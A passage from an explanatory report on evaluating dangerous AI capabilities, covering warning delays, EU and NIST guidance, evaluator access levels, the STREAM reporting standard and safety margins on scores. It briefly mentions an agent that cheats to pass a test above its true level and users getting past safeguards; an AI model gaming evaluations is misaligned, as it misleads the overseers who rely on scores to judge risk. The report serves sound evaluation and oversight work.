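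Bova and colleagues write that warnings can be late or biased because of uncertainty about the pace of progress and competition between developers. Competition can prevent developers from building good tests or acting on the results. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that evaluators can follow steady progress and limit how late they notice a jump.

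This model is theoretical, and evaluators would find its sensitivity function difficult to measure. It also leaves out errors that raise scores. An agent that cheats can appear to pass a test above its true level, which would set off the alarm too early. The results are most useful for showing how delay depends on test quality, and shouldn't be read as forecasts of the delay for real models.

### What rules and official guidance require

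Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, elicitation should match the capabilities of likely misusers. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects what it was meant to measure and not, say, a broken grader. It has external validity if the result carries over to real use, and it is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get the same result. External validity is the hardest of the three to meet here, because a result that holds only for an unskilled user is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

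Outside evaluators can match an attacker only if they have suitable access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access by what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive and how much time they have, and proposes levels that correspond to the code's requirements for external access. These distinctions affect the score because evaluators who can only send prompts can't test what a thief with the weights could achieve by fine-tuning, and those with only a few days may not have time to build a good scaffold. The proposed levels rely on public information about current access, so they may not match what companies provide.

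In the United States, the main official document on benchmark testing is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public version of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The voluntary guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. The Network's July guidance linked to the January draft, and NIST's list of announcements showed no final version in early December.

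The Network based three principles on that draft: comparability, external validity and cost control. These can conflict, for instance when a shared prompt suits some models better than others. The Network recommends always keeping the grading the same, but deciding whether to keep the prompts the same based on the evaluation's purpose. It also recommends choosing a statistic that fits the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical use and worst-case figures for risk.

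NIST has since turned to uplift studies, which examine more directly what people can do with a model by comparing how well they perform a task with and without AI help. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, NIST asks for comments on another draft, NIST SP 2400-801, by 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) An uplift study can measure what a specified group of users achieves, but the participants may still be less skilled or less persistent than the attacker of concern.

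### What developers should disclose

Even a developer that chooses a sensible margin may not give readers enough information to check it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Several of its items are relevant to whether a score could be too low.

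| Item in the report | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability | Whether the score supports the conclusion |
| Exact model version and active safety measures | Whether refusals could have lowered the score |
| Elicitation techniques | Which methods the evaluators left out |
| Mean or maximum score, uncertainty and number of runs | How much luck could have affected the score |
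| Results under other test conditions | Whether a different setup raised the score |
| What would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance | Whether the developer could have changed its criteria afterwards |
| Time for interpreting results before release | Whether anyone had time to act on them |

The standard also covers grading, human comparison scores, predictions of near-term performance and notable disagreements about what the results mean. If publishing a detail could help someone misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement in the report.

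STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet its elicitation item by fully describing a weak scaffold. But readers could then see that the scaffold was weak and allow for a larger gap between the model's score and its capability.

McCaslin and colleagues cite several independent reviews that found company reports lacking in this respect. Readers may be unable to tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits, poor elicitation or safeguards that nobody tried hard to get around. Some companies reported results only for models with safeguards in place, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got past them. Because of these omissions, readers can't estimate how far the scores fall short of the model's real capabilities, if they do.

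Outsiders can use STREAM to assess reports systematically. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to find where more detail would help readers of three company reports from spring 2025. The companies wrote all three before STREAM appeared, so any gaps show what reporting was like without the standard, not broken promises.

### Shared practices and the choice of a split

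According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a group called Evals-Consensus made a broader attempt at agreement in June 2026. It published guidance based on a public consultation and the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a supporting statement.

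The agreed general practices leave open how to divide tasks between tuning and final scoring. The Network's percentages for its three-way split are only a starting point, and the checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sets no fixed division. Evaluators instead explain what each set was for, whether the sets overlap and why the division suits their purpose.

That flexibility makes sense because the more useful score can depend on which error does more harm. In the earlier example of 20 configurations, where one averages 60% and the rest 50%, the highest score was slightly too high on average and the held-out score was 5.5 points too low. If underestimating does nine times as much harm per point as overestimating, the expected harm is about 8 units for the highest score and 72 for the held-out score.

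The upward error in the best of 20 scores works as an accidental safety margin, but readers often can't tell how large it is, so safety teams shouldn't necessarily report that score. A developer could instead add a stated margin to the held-out score. In this example, the best margin is about 20 points, which reduces the expected loss from 72 to about 19. That is still more than 8, because a score from 25 tasks is noisy, but readers can see the margin and challenge it. With more held-out tasks, the developer would need a smaller margin.
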